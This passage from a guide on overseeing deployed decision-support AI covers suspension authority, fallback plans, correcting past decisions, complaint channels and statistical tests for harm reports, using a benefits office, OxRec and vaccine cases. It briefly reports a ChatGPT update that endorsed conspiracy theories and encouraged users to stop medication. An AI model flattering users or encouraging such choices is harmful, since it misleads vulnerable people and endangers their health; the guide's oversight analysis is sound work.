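Evidence from outside the deployment can also trigger escalation. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* describes an independent test of the same model at an academic medical centre. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the reported 0.76–0.83, and missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Publishing that result did not by itself oblige the manufacturer or any hospital to respond by a set date. A deployer can create that obligation by treating a credible study that contradicts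 the provider's claims as a level 2 event.

### Who may suspend the system

Reviewers are often the first to notice a problem, as the Michigan nurses were, so the fastest way to suspend the system would be to let any reviewer do it. But this would also cause many needless suspensions. If each of the benefits office's 28 reviewers wrongly stopped the tool once a year, it would be suspended about every two weeks.

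The system owner can see from the audit results how many offices have the same problem, but may have reasons to keep the system running. Michigan's health department uses AI to check food-assistance payments before it issues them. A new federal law will require states with payment error rates above 6% to pay part of the programme's cost, and Michigan's rate was nearly 10% last year, according to Michigan Public. A civil liberties lawyer worries that this penalty gives the state an incentive to deny benefits wrongly. The penalty could also make an official reluctant to suspend a tool that seems to lower the error rate.

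A committee can include clinicians, statisticians and people with no stake in the project, but it may be slow. If it meets once a month, a problem waits two weeks on average for review, and at full use the system would make 1,000 extra wrong recommendations in that time. A committee also needs actual power, which Ofqual's advisory group lacked.

The benefits office can divide the authority to suspend the tool. Any reviewer may ignore the tool on their own case and, for a level 4 event, may stop it in their office for up to four hours while the owner decides. The owner may suspend it everywhere. The committee may suspend it even if the owner objects, and in urgent cases the chair and one other member can make that decision. This arrangement is based on reasoning about speed and incentives, so the office should rehearse it before launch and time how long a suspension takes.

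People who report a problem should be told what was done about it. Finlayson and colleagues recommend telling clinicians that their concern has been noted and, where appropriate, acted on. Staff who get no response may conclude that reporting is a waste of time.

### Automatic suspension and human judgement

Automatic suspension works well for faults that software can measure directly. If 5% of the morning's applications reach the benefits tool without an income figure, software can withhold the recommendations for those applications without waiting for a person to decide, because the tool cannot assess income it has not received.

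Automatic suspension works less well for a statistical alarm. With the lower threshold from the previous section (*h* = 3), the chart gives a false alarm about every 15 weeks. If a real deterioration happens once in two years, automatic suspension would stop the tool for about seven false alarms for every real one. With the higher threshold (*h* = 5), there would be about one false alarm for each real deterioration, but detection would take about twice as long.

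The office could use both thresholds on the same chart. When the total reaches 3, the owner has to investigate. If it reaches 5, software suspends the tool unless the owner has already recorded a reason to keep it running, so managers cannot leave the tool on by failing to decide.

Automatic suspension can be dangerous if users don't notice it. On a hospital ward, a deterioration alert that is switched off looks the same as one that has found no patients at risk. The software should display a clear notice that the alert is off, and a named person should confirm that staff on every ward have seen it.

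A deadline for stopping use of a system also depends on someone checking that it was met. US federal agencies had until April 2026 to stop using non-compliant high-impact AI, but the Department of Homeland Security did not update its public inventory until months later. FedScoop quotes an analyst asking what had happened in the meantime to systems with no recorded safeguards. Those systems may have complied throughout, but the public had no way to tell.

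Clinical trials show one way to combine fixed rules with judgement. A large trial often has an independent safety board that sees each group's results while the trial is running. The board usually has written guidelines on how large a difference between groups would justify stopping. It considers these alongside everything else it knows, then makes a recommendation to the people running the trial. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult had such a board.

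A deployer can copy a trial board's independence, written guidelines and direct access to the data. But a trial's board can compare patients who had the treatment with similar patients who did not, while a deployer usually has no comparison group once the tool is in full use. Trials also try to follow up every participant, whereas the benefits office audits one case in a hundred. A board that met every three months would be much too slow, since the benefits tool could make 6,500 extra wrong recommendations between meetings. The owner therefore needs the power to suspend the tool between reviews.

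Stopping is also simpler in many trials because ordinary care continues alongside the trial. A deployer may have dismantled its old process.

### Published escalation schemes

Several recent papers propose formal schemes for these decisions but offer little evidence that the schemes work in practice. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that each safety requirement should have a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named person responsible for escalation. This is close to the rule above, but the paper is conceptual and concerns systems that act on their own.

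*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes a score for a system's readiness and a set of "Governance Escalation States", which call for intervention as uncertainty about the system grows. Its evaluation on facial recognition systems found that a system could look acceptable on one measure of fairness while its results on others were unstable. This is a good reason to monitor more than one measure, but it does not show that an organisation using these states would act sooner or prevent more harm.

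Srivastava rejects a combined risk score. His scheme has five possible authorisation decisions, governed by eight rules. Evidence about a system expires or becomes invalid when the system changes. His worked example is an invented AI agent that handles refunds, and he says none of the scheme has been validated in practice.

Srivastava's approach to scores suits the benefits office better. One eviction would barely change an average over 10,000 applications, so a combined score could stay green after an event that should suspend the tool. His expiry dates are also worth copying, because they force someone to renew the evidence even if no alarm has gone off. An office that adopts any of these schemes should treat it as a checklist and test it in a drill.

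### Stopping the tool and falling back

The Dutch probation service's suspension of OxRec in February 2026 shows how difficult it can be to stop a system that staff use every day. OxRec estimates the risk that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend, and probation staff use it when advising prosecutors and judges. Since its introduction in 2018, the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and suspects and used some wrong numbers, according to the Dutch newspaper report *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (Metro, 2026). It often underestimated the risk.

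The Dutch justice inspectorate told the probation service and the ministry about its provisional findings in mid-2025. Its public summary, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), called on the service to fix the faults quickly or suspend the algorithm, OxRec. The service stopped using it on 12 February 2026. The responsible junior minister told parliament that the service could not have stopped earlier because it first had to prepare new working arrangements (van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*).

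Metro reports that the service used OxRec about 44,000 times a year, which suggests about 25,000 uses in the seven months it spent preparing to stop. The inspectorate had found that the faults changed the risk category for general reoffending in about 21% of cases. At that rate, about 5,000 more people received the wrong category in that time. A fallback plan written before launch could have avoided much of this delay.

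When the tool was off, the fallback was professional judgement, with a colleague checking the advice, according to the briefing note *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). But Metro reports that internal communications had described staff's judgement as no more reliable than tossing a coin. An organisation that tells its staff this will struggle to rely on their judgement when it suspends the tool.

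The benefits office first stops new recommendations and records the exact time. It also has to hide recommendations already attached to undecided applications, or reviewers will keep seeing them for days. The tool can keep running with its output hidden from reviewers to provide data for the investigation, unless the problem is that the office should not be processing the data at all.

The next step is to move the work to people who can do it. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes to decide an application without the tool, but six minutes to check a recommendation. The office's 28 reviewers have about 1,000 hours a week, enough for 4,000 unaided decisions. With 10,000 applications arriving each week, the backlog would grow by 6,000 a week. Late payments could then harm more people than the 500 extra wrong recommendations would have.

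Suspending the tool only for the affected applicants may be manageable. If the fault affects only self-employed applicants, who make up 15% of the total, reviewers would need 375 hours for those applications and 850 for the rest. The office would be 225 hours short, or about six reviewers. Suspending the tool completely would require about 42 more reviewers. The stage gate for full use should therefore require a list of trained staff the office can borrow and rules for putting the most urgent applications first.

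Rolling back to an earlier version is quicker, but it helps only if an update caused the problem. If the government has changed the savings limit, the earlier version will make the same mistake. The office also needs to be sure the earlier version will still be available, which it can require in its contract with the provider.

### Finding and correcting past decisions

Suspending the tool does nothing for people whose cases the office has already decided. With 100 audits a week and the lower alarm threshold, the office takes 1.7 weeks on average to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%. The extra wrong recommendations in that time are:

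applications a week × (0.15 − 0.10) × 1.7

This gives 85 extra wrong recommendations in the pilot and 850 at full use. If reviewers catch half, about 425 of the 850 become wrong decisions. At full use, each further day before the suspension adds about 100 wrong recommendations, assuming a five-day week.

The office cannot look for only those 850. At full use, the tool handled 17,000 applications in that period and was wrong about 2,550 of them, including 1,700 it would have got wrong anyway. Rechecking all 17,000 at 15 minutes each would take 4,250 hours, more than four weeks of work for all 28 reviewers.

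If the office knows the cause, it can search for the affected files. Otherwise it should start with the people who are still being harmed. If the tool recommended investigating 20% of applicants, rechecking those 3,400 files would take 850 hours. An expert can audit a random sample of the other files to decide whether they all need rechecking.

The office also has to estimate when the problem began. The best simple estimate is the last audit at which the running total on the CUSUM chart was zero. The real date could be earlier, so the office should work back through samples from the preceding weeks until the error rate looks normal.

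The Dutch probation service did not do this kind of look-back. Van Bruggen said nobody could establish afterwards whether the faults had changed staff's advice, because human judgement cannot be reconstructed. But according to the ministry's note, staff consulted OxRec as a "mirror" at the end of their assessment. The service could have recorded their judgement just before that step and compared it with the final advice.

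Even without that record, a service that still has the data can recalculate the risk scores and reassess people whose category changes, starting with those still subject to a decision. Reassessment could show whether a decision needs to change now, but it would not prove that the tool caused that decision.

To correct a decision, the benefits office should restart any wrongly stopped payment, pay what it owes, and tell the applicant what went wrong. It should also inform anyone who received the wrong result, such as a fraud team or another agency. If the office overpaid someone by mistake, taking the money back could cause new hardship, so someone outside the tool's team should decide whether to recover it. The owner should check separately whether the law requires an incident report.

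### Finding the cause and restarting

The cause of a problem determines what has to be fixed and who else may be affected. One of OxRec's original developers told NL Times that the errors came from the way the software had been implemented locally. If so, retraining the model would not have fixed them, and users in other countries might not be affected. Comparing the software's scores for a few invented people with scores worked out by hand could have exposed the swapped formulas before launch. The inspectorate also found that the underlying data were outdated and came from a different group of people, so correcting the formulas would not be enough.

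After a repair, the benefits tool should first process the cases that exposed the fault. It should then pass a silent trial on new cases, because a provider can fix the known examples without fixing the general problem. The office could reuse its original limit of 48 errors in 400 cases. Auditing that many cases takes four weeks at 100 a week. The office should resume with a small number of applications and measure again how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations and reject correct ones, because reviewers who have just seen the tool fail may reject more of its good advice.

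The Dutch ministry's note says that OxRec will return once the service has made all the improvements. The inspectorate will check progress every six months, and the ministry expected to report to parliament in autumn 2026. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry, last changed in February 2026, lists the tool as "In development". A restart rule should also require the service to show that the repaired tool gives accurate results for the people now on probation, because completing the improvements does not by itself show this.

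The office should also set a deadline, such as six months, after which the committee must either approve a new repair plan or retire the tool. To make that decision, the committee needs a clear idea of what the tool is supposed to achieve. Dutch police used a crime-prediction system nationwide from 2017 until December 2025, then stopped because they could not tell whether it was useful. According to NL Times' *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS*, the police said the system never had clear goals or measurable criteria for success.

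## Collecting concerns from affected people and reading them as evidence

An escalation rule has no effect until somebody notices a problem, and staff may notice some problems, like the out-of-date record described earlier, only when an applicant complains. An audit of the files also cannot show that some people dropped their claims when they received a letter saying they were under investigation. CARE's *Overview of Feedback Channels* (2019), a guide for aid workers, notes that feedback given directly to staff can reveal effects that "fall outside monitoring rubrics".

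*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a consumer product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT with a serious fault that its own tests had not revealed. Users soon posted examples of the new version endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

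The office cannot work out an error rate from complaints, because people who complain may be mistaken and people with no problem rarely write in. But it can use the complaints to decide which files an expert should review next.

### Why few complaints arrive

Some people, like the UK's asylum claimants, do not know that AI was used. Many do not know how an organisation made its decision even when no AI was involved. The *Grand Bargain briefing note* (2018) reports surveys of people who received cash aid, in which 61% of those in Turkey and about 88% of those in Kenya did not know how the aid agencies had selected recipients. People who do not know the criteria cannot tell whether an official misapplied them.

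Affected people also need to know where to complain. Ground Truth Solutions (2021), an organisation that surveys people receiving aid, found that only 26% of respondents in the Central African Republic knew how to give feedback or complain. Of those who had complained, 36% got a response, and people who get no answer have little reason to try again.

Fear probably stops others from complaining. A benefit applicant depends on the office they would complain about, and may expect a complaint to bring closer scrutiny of their claim. Language, disability and lack of time also make complaining harder. Healthwatch West Sussex's *Learning from complaints* describes a service that helps people complain about the National Health Service. Demand for the service rose in 2025–26, particularly among people with complex needs such as mental illness, isolation, language barriers or no internet access. Many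 of them might not have complained without help.

People may also blame themselves. An applicant whose claim stalls can easily assume they filled in the form wrongly. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harmful, especially when they did not know what had happened to others.

The effects of these barriers multiply. Suppose that at full use the benefits tool wrongly recommends investigating 600 people a week and reviewers accept half of those recommendations, so 300 people are wrongly investigated. If a quarter of those 300 know how to complain, and one in five of that quarter does, the office receives 15 complaints. With only 15 complaints from 10,000 decisions, the tool appears to be working well.

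A rise in complaints is also hard to interpret. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025-2026* describes record demand from people who felt let down by UK health and government services. Services may have got worse, or more people may have learned they could complain.

### Comparing the channels

No single channel reaches everyone. The speeds in this table are estimates for the benefits office, and a deployer should replace them with its own.

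| Channel | Whom it reaches | Time to a warning | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | People who received a bad decision and understood it | Weeks to months | Wrong payments, and people who gave up |
| Open complaint line | People with time, confidence and a phone or internet access | Days | People who distrust the office or have not heard of the line |
| Advice agencies and unions | People who trust someone outside the office | Days to weeks | People with no adviser |
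| Standing citizen panel | A few members who have time to learn how the system works | The next meeting | Rare faults |
| Outreach | People who would never contact the office | Weeks to arrange | Problems that begin between visits |

An appeal produces the best evidence about one case, because somebody has to reopen the file, but each tribunal or appeals officer sees only a single dispute. An adviser who meets five clients in a month whose loans were misread in the same way can recognise a pattern that none of the five could see. A panel is most useful for questions about the design, such as whether the tool should use a certain kind of data, and it can raise them before launch, as Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients did.

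The best figures on which channels people use are about a much more sensitive subject, sexual exploitation, abuse and harassment in the aid sector. The *SEAH Harmonised Reporting Scheme (HRS) Snapshot* (2026) from CHS Alliance, a network of aid organisations, covers 145 reports over six months. About half concerned aid recipients and their communities. Of those, 16% came in by app or email, 8% by hotline and 5% through a complaint box. Victims themselves made only 15% of the reports. According to CHS Alliance, people in these communities still report mainly to individuals they know and trust, even where formal channels exist. Formal channels were more common when the victim was an aid worker, with 34% of those reports coming in by app or email.

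The sample is small, and CHS Alliance warns that it is not representative. People may also be more willing to use a hotline to report a late payment than to report abuse. But the preference for a familiar person also appears in the Central African Republic, where 62% of people wanted to give feedback face to face.

A deployer should therefore expect many concerns to reach a receptionist, a nurse or a caseworker first, and those concerns are lost unless that person writes them down. CARE warns that staff may find recording feedback a distraction, or may hold it back because they think it reflects badly on their work. A one-minute form helps reduce the distraction, and managers can promise not to count concerns against the employee who logs them.

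Outreach can reveal problems that complaint forms don't cover. *Putting people and communities at the centre of humanitarian action*, from the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), describes a meeting between aid agencies and displaced people in Taragok, South Sudan. After three years on food aid, the residents wanted to farm instead. Agencies gave some of them seeds and tools and persuaded local leaders to allocate land, and some later harvested a good crop. A complaint line for late or missing food deliveries would probably not have revealed that they wanted to farm.

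### What aid agencies have learned

Aid agencies have spent years building feedback systems for people who depend on them and have little power over them. Their main voluntary code, the Core Humanitarian Standard, sets out nine commitments. The fifth used to promise "access to safe and responsive mechanisms to handle complaints", but in the 2024 edition it promises that people "can safely report concerns and complaints and get them addressed" (CHS Alliance, 2024). An agency could arguably have met the old wording by providing a hotline, even if nobody used it.

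Several of the detailed requirements would suit a benefits office or a hospital:

- Provide ways to complain that are safe and accessible for every group.
- Check regularly that people know how to complain and what will happen when they do.
- Investigate complaints, or refer them to someone who can.
- Break data down by group, while asking as little of people as possible.
- Tell people what the organisation learned from feedback and what it changed.

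The second of these is easy to measure. The benefits office could phone 100 randomly chosen applicants each quarter and ask how they would question a decision. If 26 knew, the true share would be between about 17% and 35%. Even at the top of that range, most applicants would not know how to do so, and the office could learn very little from the number of complaints.

Agencies have found this commitment hard to meet. In CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2022* (2022), organisations assessed against the earlier edition averaged 1.94 for handling complaints, the lowest score of the nine commitments. The next lowest was 2.41. CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026) concludes that complaint mechanisms and reporting requirements have multiplied without consistently changing how agencies behave. Organisations that measured themselves repeatedly did improve,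 most of all in the hardest areas, but they may have been keener than average to begin with, since the largest agencies have not taken part.

The 2026 report also finds that community engagement is among the first functions agencies cut when they are short of money. A benefits office that introduces a tool to save money faces the same temptation, so the stage gate for full use could require a funded complaint channel.

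### What to record

The office can learn much more about the tool from a complaint if someone can link it to the recommendation behind the decision. The Nile Basin Initiative's *Complaint Form and Register*, a template from an intergovernmental body, has fields for a log number, dates, the type of complaint, how it arrived, the location, and the person's age and gender. A deployer of decision-support AI needs a few more fields to make that link.

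| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Case number | An expert can open the file and see what the reviewer saw |
| Dates of the decision and the complaint | The tool may have changed in between |
| System version and settings on the date of the decision | The office can compare versions |
| Stage, and whether the reviewer saw the output | A hidden recommendation cannot have influenced the reviewer |
| The person's own account, and what they want | Categories written in advance leave out new problems |
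| Channel, and any organisation that helped | The office can recognise an organised campaign |
| What the office found and changed | Someone can check that a complaint led to action |

If an applicant complains in June about a decision made in March, and the provider updated the tool in April, a register with only the June date would link the complaint to the wrong version.

The stage also matters because complaints about decisions made during the silent trial, which the tool cannot influence, provide a baseline. If the complaint rate doubles in the pilot, the tool may be the cause, but the increase may also be because the office has just told everyone about the tool and how to complain about it.

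All this detail can expose the person who complained. The *Feedback mechanism SOP*, a model procedure from the aid agency Catholic Relief Services (CRS), defines confidentiality as making sure that nobody shares information about a person without permission. In the benefits office, the register could hold a random code instead of a name, with the key in a separate file that only the complaints team can open. Reviewers who handle a person's later claims should not be able to see that the person complained. The office should also avoid publishing very small counts, because "one complaint from a wheelchair user in the northern district" may identify someone.

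Anonymous complaints are safer for the person complaining but harder to investigate. Instead of a case number, the office can ask for the week of the decision and the type of claim, which are often enough to work out the version and stage. It can also give the person a reference number to look up the reply without giving a name.

### Testing whether a group is over-represented

Once reports accumulate, the office can check whether any group sends a disproportionate number of them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) presents a way to test this as each report arrives.

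Let *p* be the group's share of everyone the system affects, and *q* its long-run share of reports. The office chooses a factor β (beta) and tests two hypotheses:

*H*₀: *q* ≤ β × *p* (the group's share of reports is at most β times its share of applicants)

*H*₁: *q* > β × *p* (its share of reports is larger than that)

If the test rejects *H*₀, the group reports more than β times as often as the average applicant. It might be harmed more, or it might simply complain more readily. To separate the two, note that a group's reports per applicant equal its harms per applicant multiplied by its reports per harm. Dividing by the same quantities for all applicants gives:

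*q* / *p* = relative risk × (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The office has to assume a limit, *b*, on the ratio in brackets. If that ratio is at most *b*, then:

relative risk ≥ β / *b*

In the benefits office, one group makes up 10% of applicants. Suppose the test shows that its long-run share of reports is at least 17.5%, so β is 1.75. If the group sends at most 25% more reports per harm than average, *b* is 1.25, and its risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The ratio counts every report, including those from people the office treated correctly, so *b* must also allow for mistaken complaints.

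The 17.5% is a lower bound from the test, and the group's share of reports in the register has to be well above it. If 35 of the first 200 reports came from the group, its share of those reports would be exactly 17.5%, but chance could easily produce that from a true share of 14%. The table shows how many reports from the group the office would need to conclude, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, that the true share is above 17.5%.

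| Total reports | Observed share of 17.5% | Needed for one planned check | Needed when checking after every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 35 | 45 (22.5%) | 57 (28.5%) |
| 1,000 | 175 | 196 (19.6%) | 224 (22.4%) |

The last column uses an approximate single-group test from the 2025 paper. This test requires more because, like the CUSUM chart, it allows for repeated checks.

Dai and colleagues prefer a second test, which works like a series of bets against *H*₀. The office starts with an imaginary stake of 1. A report from the group multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(1 − β*p*), and any other report multiplies it by 1 − λβ*p*, where λ (lambda) is the size of the bet. With β*p* at 0.175 and λ at 0.4, those factors are 1.33 and 0.93. The office raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20, because if *H*₀ is true, the stake does not grow on average and the chance that it ever gets that high is at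 most 5%. If the group's true share of reports were 25%, the alarm would take roughly 180 reports, or 12 weeks at 15 complaints a week. The full method adjusts λ as reports arrive.

The office raises the required stake in proportion to the number of groups it tests at once. This delays the alarm only slightly, because the stake grows by multiplication.

A second formula in the paper gives a lower bound on the share of the group that suffered harm. Let *T* be how often harmed members report and *F* how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the overall reporting rate. If *T* is greater than *F*, the share harmed is at least (β − *F*) / (*T* − *F*). If β is 1.5, *T* is 2 and *F* is 1, at least half the group suffered harm. If *F* is 1.5 instead, the bound falls to zero, so the result depends heavily on *F*, which the office can't observe in the reports.

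### The vaccine and mortgage tests

The 2025 paper first applied the method to a known side effect of COVID-19 vaccines, a higher risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) among young men. The researchers took real reports of myocarditis from the US vaccine safety database in the order they had arrived in 2021, and compared 29 groups by age and sex.

With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The approximate test flagged the older group after 34 reports, and a stricter version did so after 69. Even with β set to 3, the betting test needed only 80 reports.

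This was a favourable case because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, although early case studies could have prompted the same search at the time. Doctors and manufacturers also have to send in certain reports, while a benefits office relies on applicants to come forward.

The mortgage test was harder. It used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Applicants counted as harmed if they were refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt for their income. No applicants had reported anything, so the researchers simulated which ones would. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports. The relative risk is for the first group the test identified.

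| Who reports most | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports needed at β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan, equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| People with the weakest finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The method found groups with a clearly raised risk even when most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm. A high β required far more reports. At 15 complaints a week, the benefits office would take about ten months to collect 638 reports and 21 years to collect 16,425. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it, which their method allows without extra false alarms.

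The faster, approximate test also sometimes stopped on groups with little excess risk. When people with the weakest finances reported most and β was 1.6, it stopped after 271 reports, on groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05. The average was 1.47 and 1.58 at neighbouring values of β, so 1.05 may be an outlier, but the betting test had no similarly low result.

### What the reports cannot show

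The whole inference depends on *b*, which cannot be estimated from complaints alone. The mortgage simulation suggests that a *b* of 1.25 may be too optimistic. Even in the reporting pattern closest to ideal, one group sent 1.4 times the average number of reports per harm. When everyone who was refused a loan filed a report, the highest ratio was 2.3. If *b* were 2.3, the benefits office's β of 1.75 would give a lower bound of 0.76, which is no evidence of extra risk.

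The office can calculate how large *b* would have to be to fully explain the result. Here it is 1.75, so the group would have to send 75% more reports per harm than average. Staff and advice agencies may have a view on whether that is plausible. The office could also contact people whose cases the random audit found to be wrong and ask whether they had complained. That would give a rough estimate of reports per harm for each group, though it would take many audits.

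The office could group applications by version of the tool, district or type of income instead of by demographics, just as Dai and colleagues suggest grouping by batches of a medicine. If it assigned applications to two versions at random, the two groups of applicants would have similar reporting habits, and a *b* close to 1 would be much easier to defend.

Organised campaigns break another assumption, that each report arrives independently. Suppose a group has sent 20 of the first 200 reports, or 10%, which matches its share of applicants. An advice agency then helps 50 more people from the group to complain. The group now accounts for 70 of 250 reports, or 28%, which is enough to trigger the approximate test at β = 1.75. Those 50 complaints may all be justified, and the office should read them. But the increase came from the agency's help, and other groups may have just as many unreported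 problems. The register needs to record who helped with each report so that the office can repeat the test without the campaign's reports.

Small groups are at a disadvantage here, as they are in audits. If two groups are over-represented in the reports by the same factor, the test will usually identify the larger one first, because smaller groups send fewer reports. A group that makes up 1% of applicants might send one every few weeks.

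The tool can be unsafe even when the test finds nothing. If a group is harmed at twice the average rate but reports each harm half as often, its share of reports matches its share of applicants, and the test does not flag it. The test also misses the problem if the tool gets worse for everybody at once, because it compares groups' shares of reports and ignores the total. The random audit has to cover both cases.

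### Which reporting systems led to action

The second paper by Dai and colleagues describes what happened to reports in several existing systems. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. The researchers know of no enforcement action or law prompted by patterns in the complaint database, although academics have found worrying patterns there. Health agencies monitor the vaccine database for unusually common side effects and have discovered several that way.

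Two volunteer projects also combined individual reports. RegretsReporter, a browser extension from the Mozilla Foundation, collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. The reports indicated that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible, and that people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. FairFare gathered pay data from ride-hailing drivers, who used the results to organise, and the project influenced legislation.

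Dai and colleagues conclude that combining reports is necessary for wider change, though perhaps not sufficient. They chose only a handful of cases, so this is more a reasonable hypothesis than a finding. The ChatGPT update fits the hypothesis only loosely, because nobody formally counted the complaints. OpenAI could also fix the problem easily by restoring the previous version. Reddit posts about people developing delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT described a problem that was harder to fix, and they did not lead to a comparable public response.

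A provider that collects concerns itself can change its product fastest, but it can also keep the results to itself. An outside group can publish what it finds but may run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists. A deployer can change how its staff use the tool and press the provider to fix it. The benefits office could share anonymised totals with an advice agency, so that people other than managers can see a pattern.

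The office should decide beforehand what it will do if a test is positive. It could treat the result as a level 2 alarm and have the expert check the group's cases. If the average error rate is 10% and the group's is 14%, the expert would need to check about 390 randomly chosen files to confirm the difference, which would take about 195 hours. Reading the 57 complaints behind the alarm would take less than 30 hours. If several complaints point to the same fault and the expert can reproduce it, the office can act without waiting for the larger audit.

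## Answering community concerns quickly

Suppose an advice agency writes to the benefits office in the second month of the pilot. The agency believes that the tool treats self-employed people's turnover as profit, and that the office is therefore investigating people who earn very little. It also objects to scoring benefit applicants at all. Nobody yet knows whether the tool misreads turnover, and no audit can settle whether the office should score applicants.

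### From complaint to published answer

The office could set itself these limits, counted in working days unless stated.

| Step | What the office does about the letter | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Gives the agency a named contact, a reference number and the date of the next reply | 1 day |
| Judge urgency | Asks who has lost money they need now, and how many others the fault could affect | 1 day |
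| Protect those at risk | Keeps paying the agency's clients while it checks their cases | 2 days |
| Investigate | Re-examines the clients' files, then a random sample of similar ones | 10 days for the clients, 4 weeks for the tool |
| Decide | The system owner records a finding and what will change | 2 days after the finding |
| Remedy | Corrects the decisions and searches for others with the same fault | Starts within 5 days of the finding |
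| Tell the community | Publishes the concern, the finding and the change, and writes to the agency | 10 days after the finding |

Deadlines for answering complaints vary widely. In England, the 2009 NHS complaints regulations give a hospital three working days to acknowledge a complaint and up to six months to answer it before the hospital has to explain the delay. The local government ombudsman's 2024 code gives councils five working days to acknowledge a complaint and ten more to reply, plus 20 for a review if the person is still unhappy. UK data-protection law allows 30 days for the acknowledgement alone. These deadlines cover only replies to the person who complained, so a deployer has to set its own deadline for finding out whether other people have the same problem.

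The benefits office protects applicants before it investigates because an applicant may not be able to wait four weeks for money. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that, subject to the law, staff not start or continue recovering a debt while the person disputes it. If the advice agency is wrong, the benefits office will have overpaid a few people for a few weeks, but if the agency is right, a stopped payment could have led to someone losing their home.

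### Separating errors from objections to the system

An expert can re-examine files to find out whether the tool misreads turnover. But the decision whether to score applicants for suspicion at all involves privacy, fairness and public money, and making the tool more accurate would not settle it. Someone with a mandate should decide, such as the elected council that runs the office or, in a hospital, the board. The project team can supply evidence but should not make the decision, because it would be ruling on its own project.

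The office should therefore log the agency's letter as two concerns, each with its own deadline and its own person to answer it. Otherwise the team can easily fix the turnover fault, reply that it has dealt with the letter, and leave the objection unanswered.

Some questions that look technical also need an answer from someone with the authority to decide what is fair. In an early test of Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports. By that measure, it was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch applicants and 33.3% of the others did not need investigating, which suggests a bias against Dutch applicants. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, narrowing the gap on one measure can widen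 it on another. Choosing between the measures means deciding which unfairness matters more, which a statistician can't settle by calculation.

### When to pause before a concern is proven

The office also has to decide what the tool does during the four weeks of checking. Suppose the agency's claim about turnover has a 20% chance of being right and, if right, means 50 extra wrong decisions a week:

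expected cost of waiting = 0.20 × 50 × 4 = 40 wrong decisions

Pausing the tool has a downside too, because the old process also makes mistakes. In the pilot, the tool and its reviewers together get about 95 of 1,000 decisions wrong when the tool is working normally. The table compares four weeks of leaving the tool on with four weeks of the old process.

| Old process: wrong decisions per 1,000 | Extra errors if the office pauses | Expected extra errors if it does not | Fewer errors |
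|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 | Pause |
| 105 | 40 | 40 | Equal |
| 120 | 100 | 40 | Keep the tool on |

A longer check increases the errors from pausing and from continuing in the same proportion, so a slow check is not in itself a reason to pause. The decision depends on whether 0.20 × 50, or ten a week, exceeds the old process's extra weekly errors. The office can make this comparison only if it measured the old process before launch.

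The 20% chance is an estimate, but the office can work out what chance would justify a pause. If the old process makes five more errors a week than the tool, pausing is worthwhile when the chance is above 5 / 50, or 10%. The office can also record its estimates and check them later. If they are accurate, about one in five of the concerns it gave a 20% chance should turn out to be right.

The answer can change if some errors are more serious than others. Suppose the turnover fault would stop payments to people who need them, while the old process's extra errors are mostly small overpayments. If the office treats one stopped payment as five times as bad as an overpayment, the 40 expected errors count as 200, which is more than even the 100 in the bottom row. The expected value of 40 also does not show the spread of outcomes, which is an 80% chance of no extra errors and a 20% chance of 200.

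The comparison should also include delays. Deciding 1,000 applications without the tool takes 150 more hours a week than checking its recommendations, which is the work of about four more reviewers. Without those extra reviewers, pausing the tool would make some payments late. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of ChatGPT within about a week, whereas the Dutch probation service took seven months to prepare to work without OxRec.

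Pausing the tool only for the 150 self-employed applicants each week would add far fewer errors. Even in the bottom row, the old process would make only about 15 extra errors in four weeks, assuming it does no worse with self-employed people than with others.

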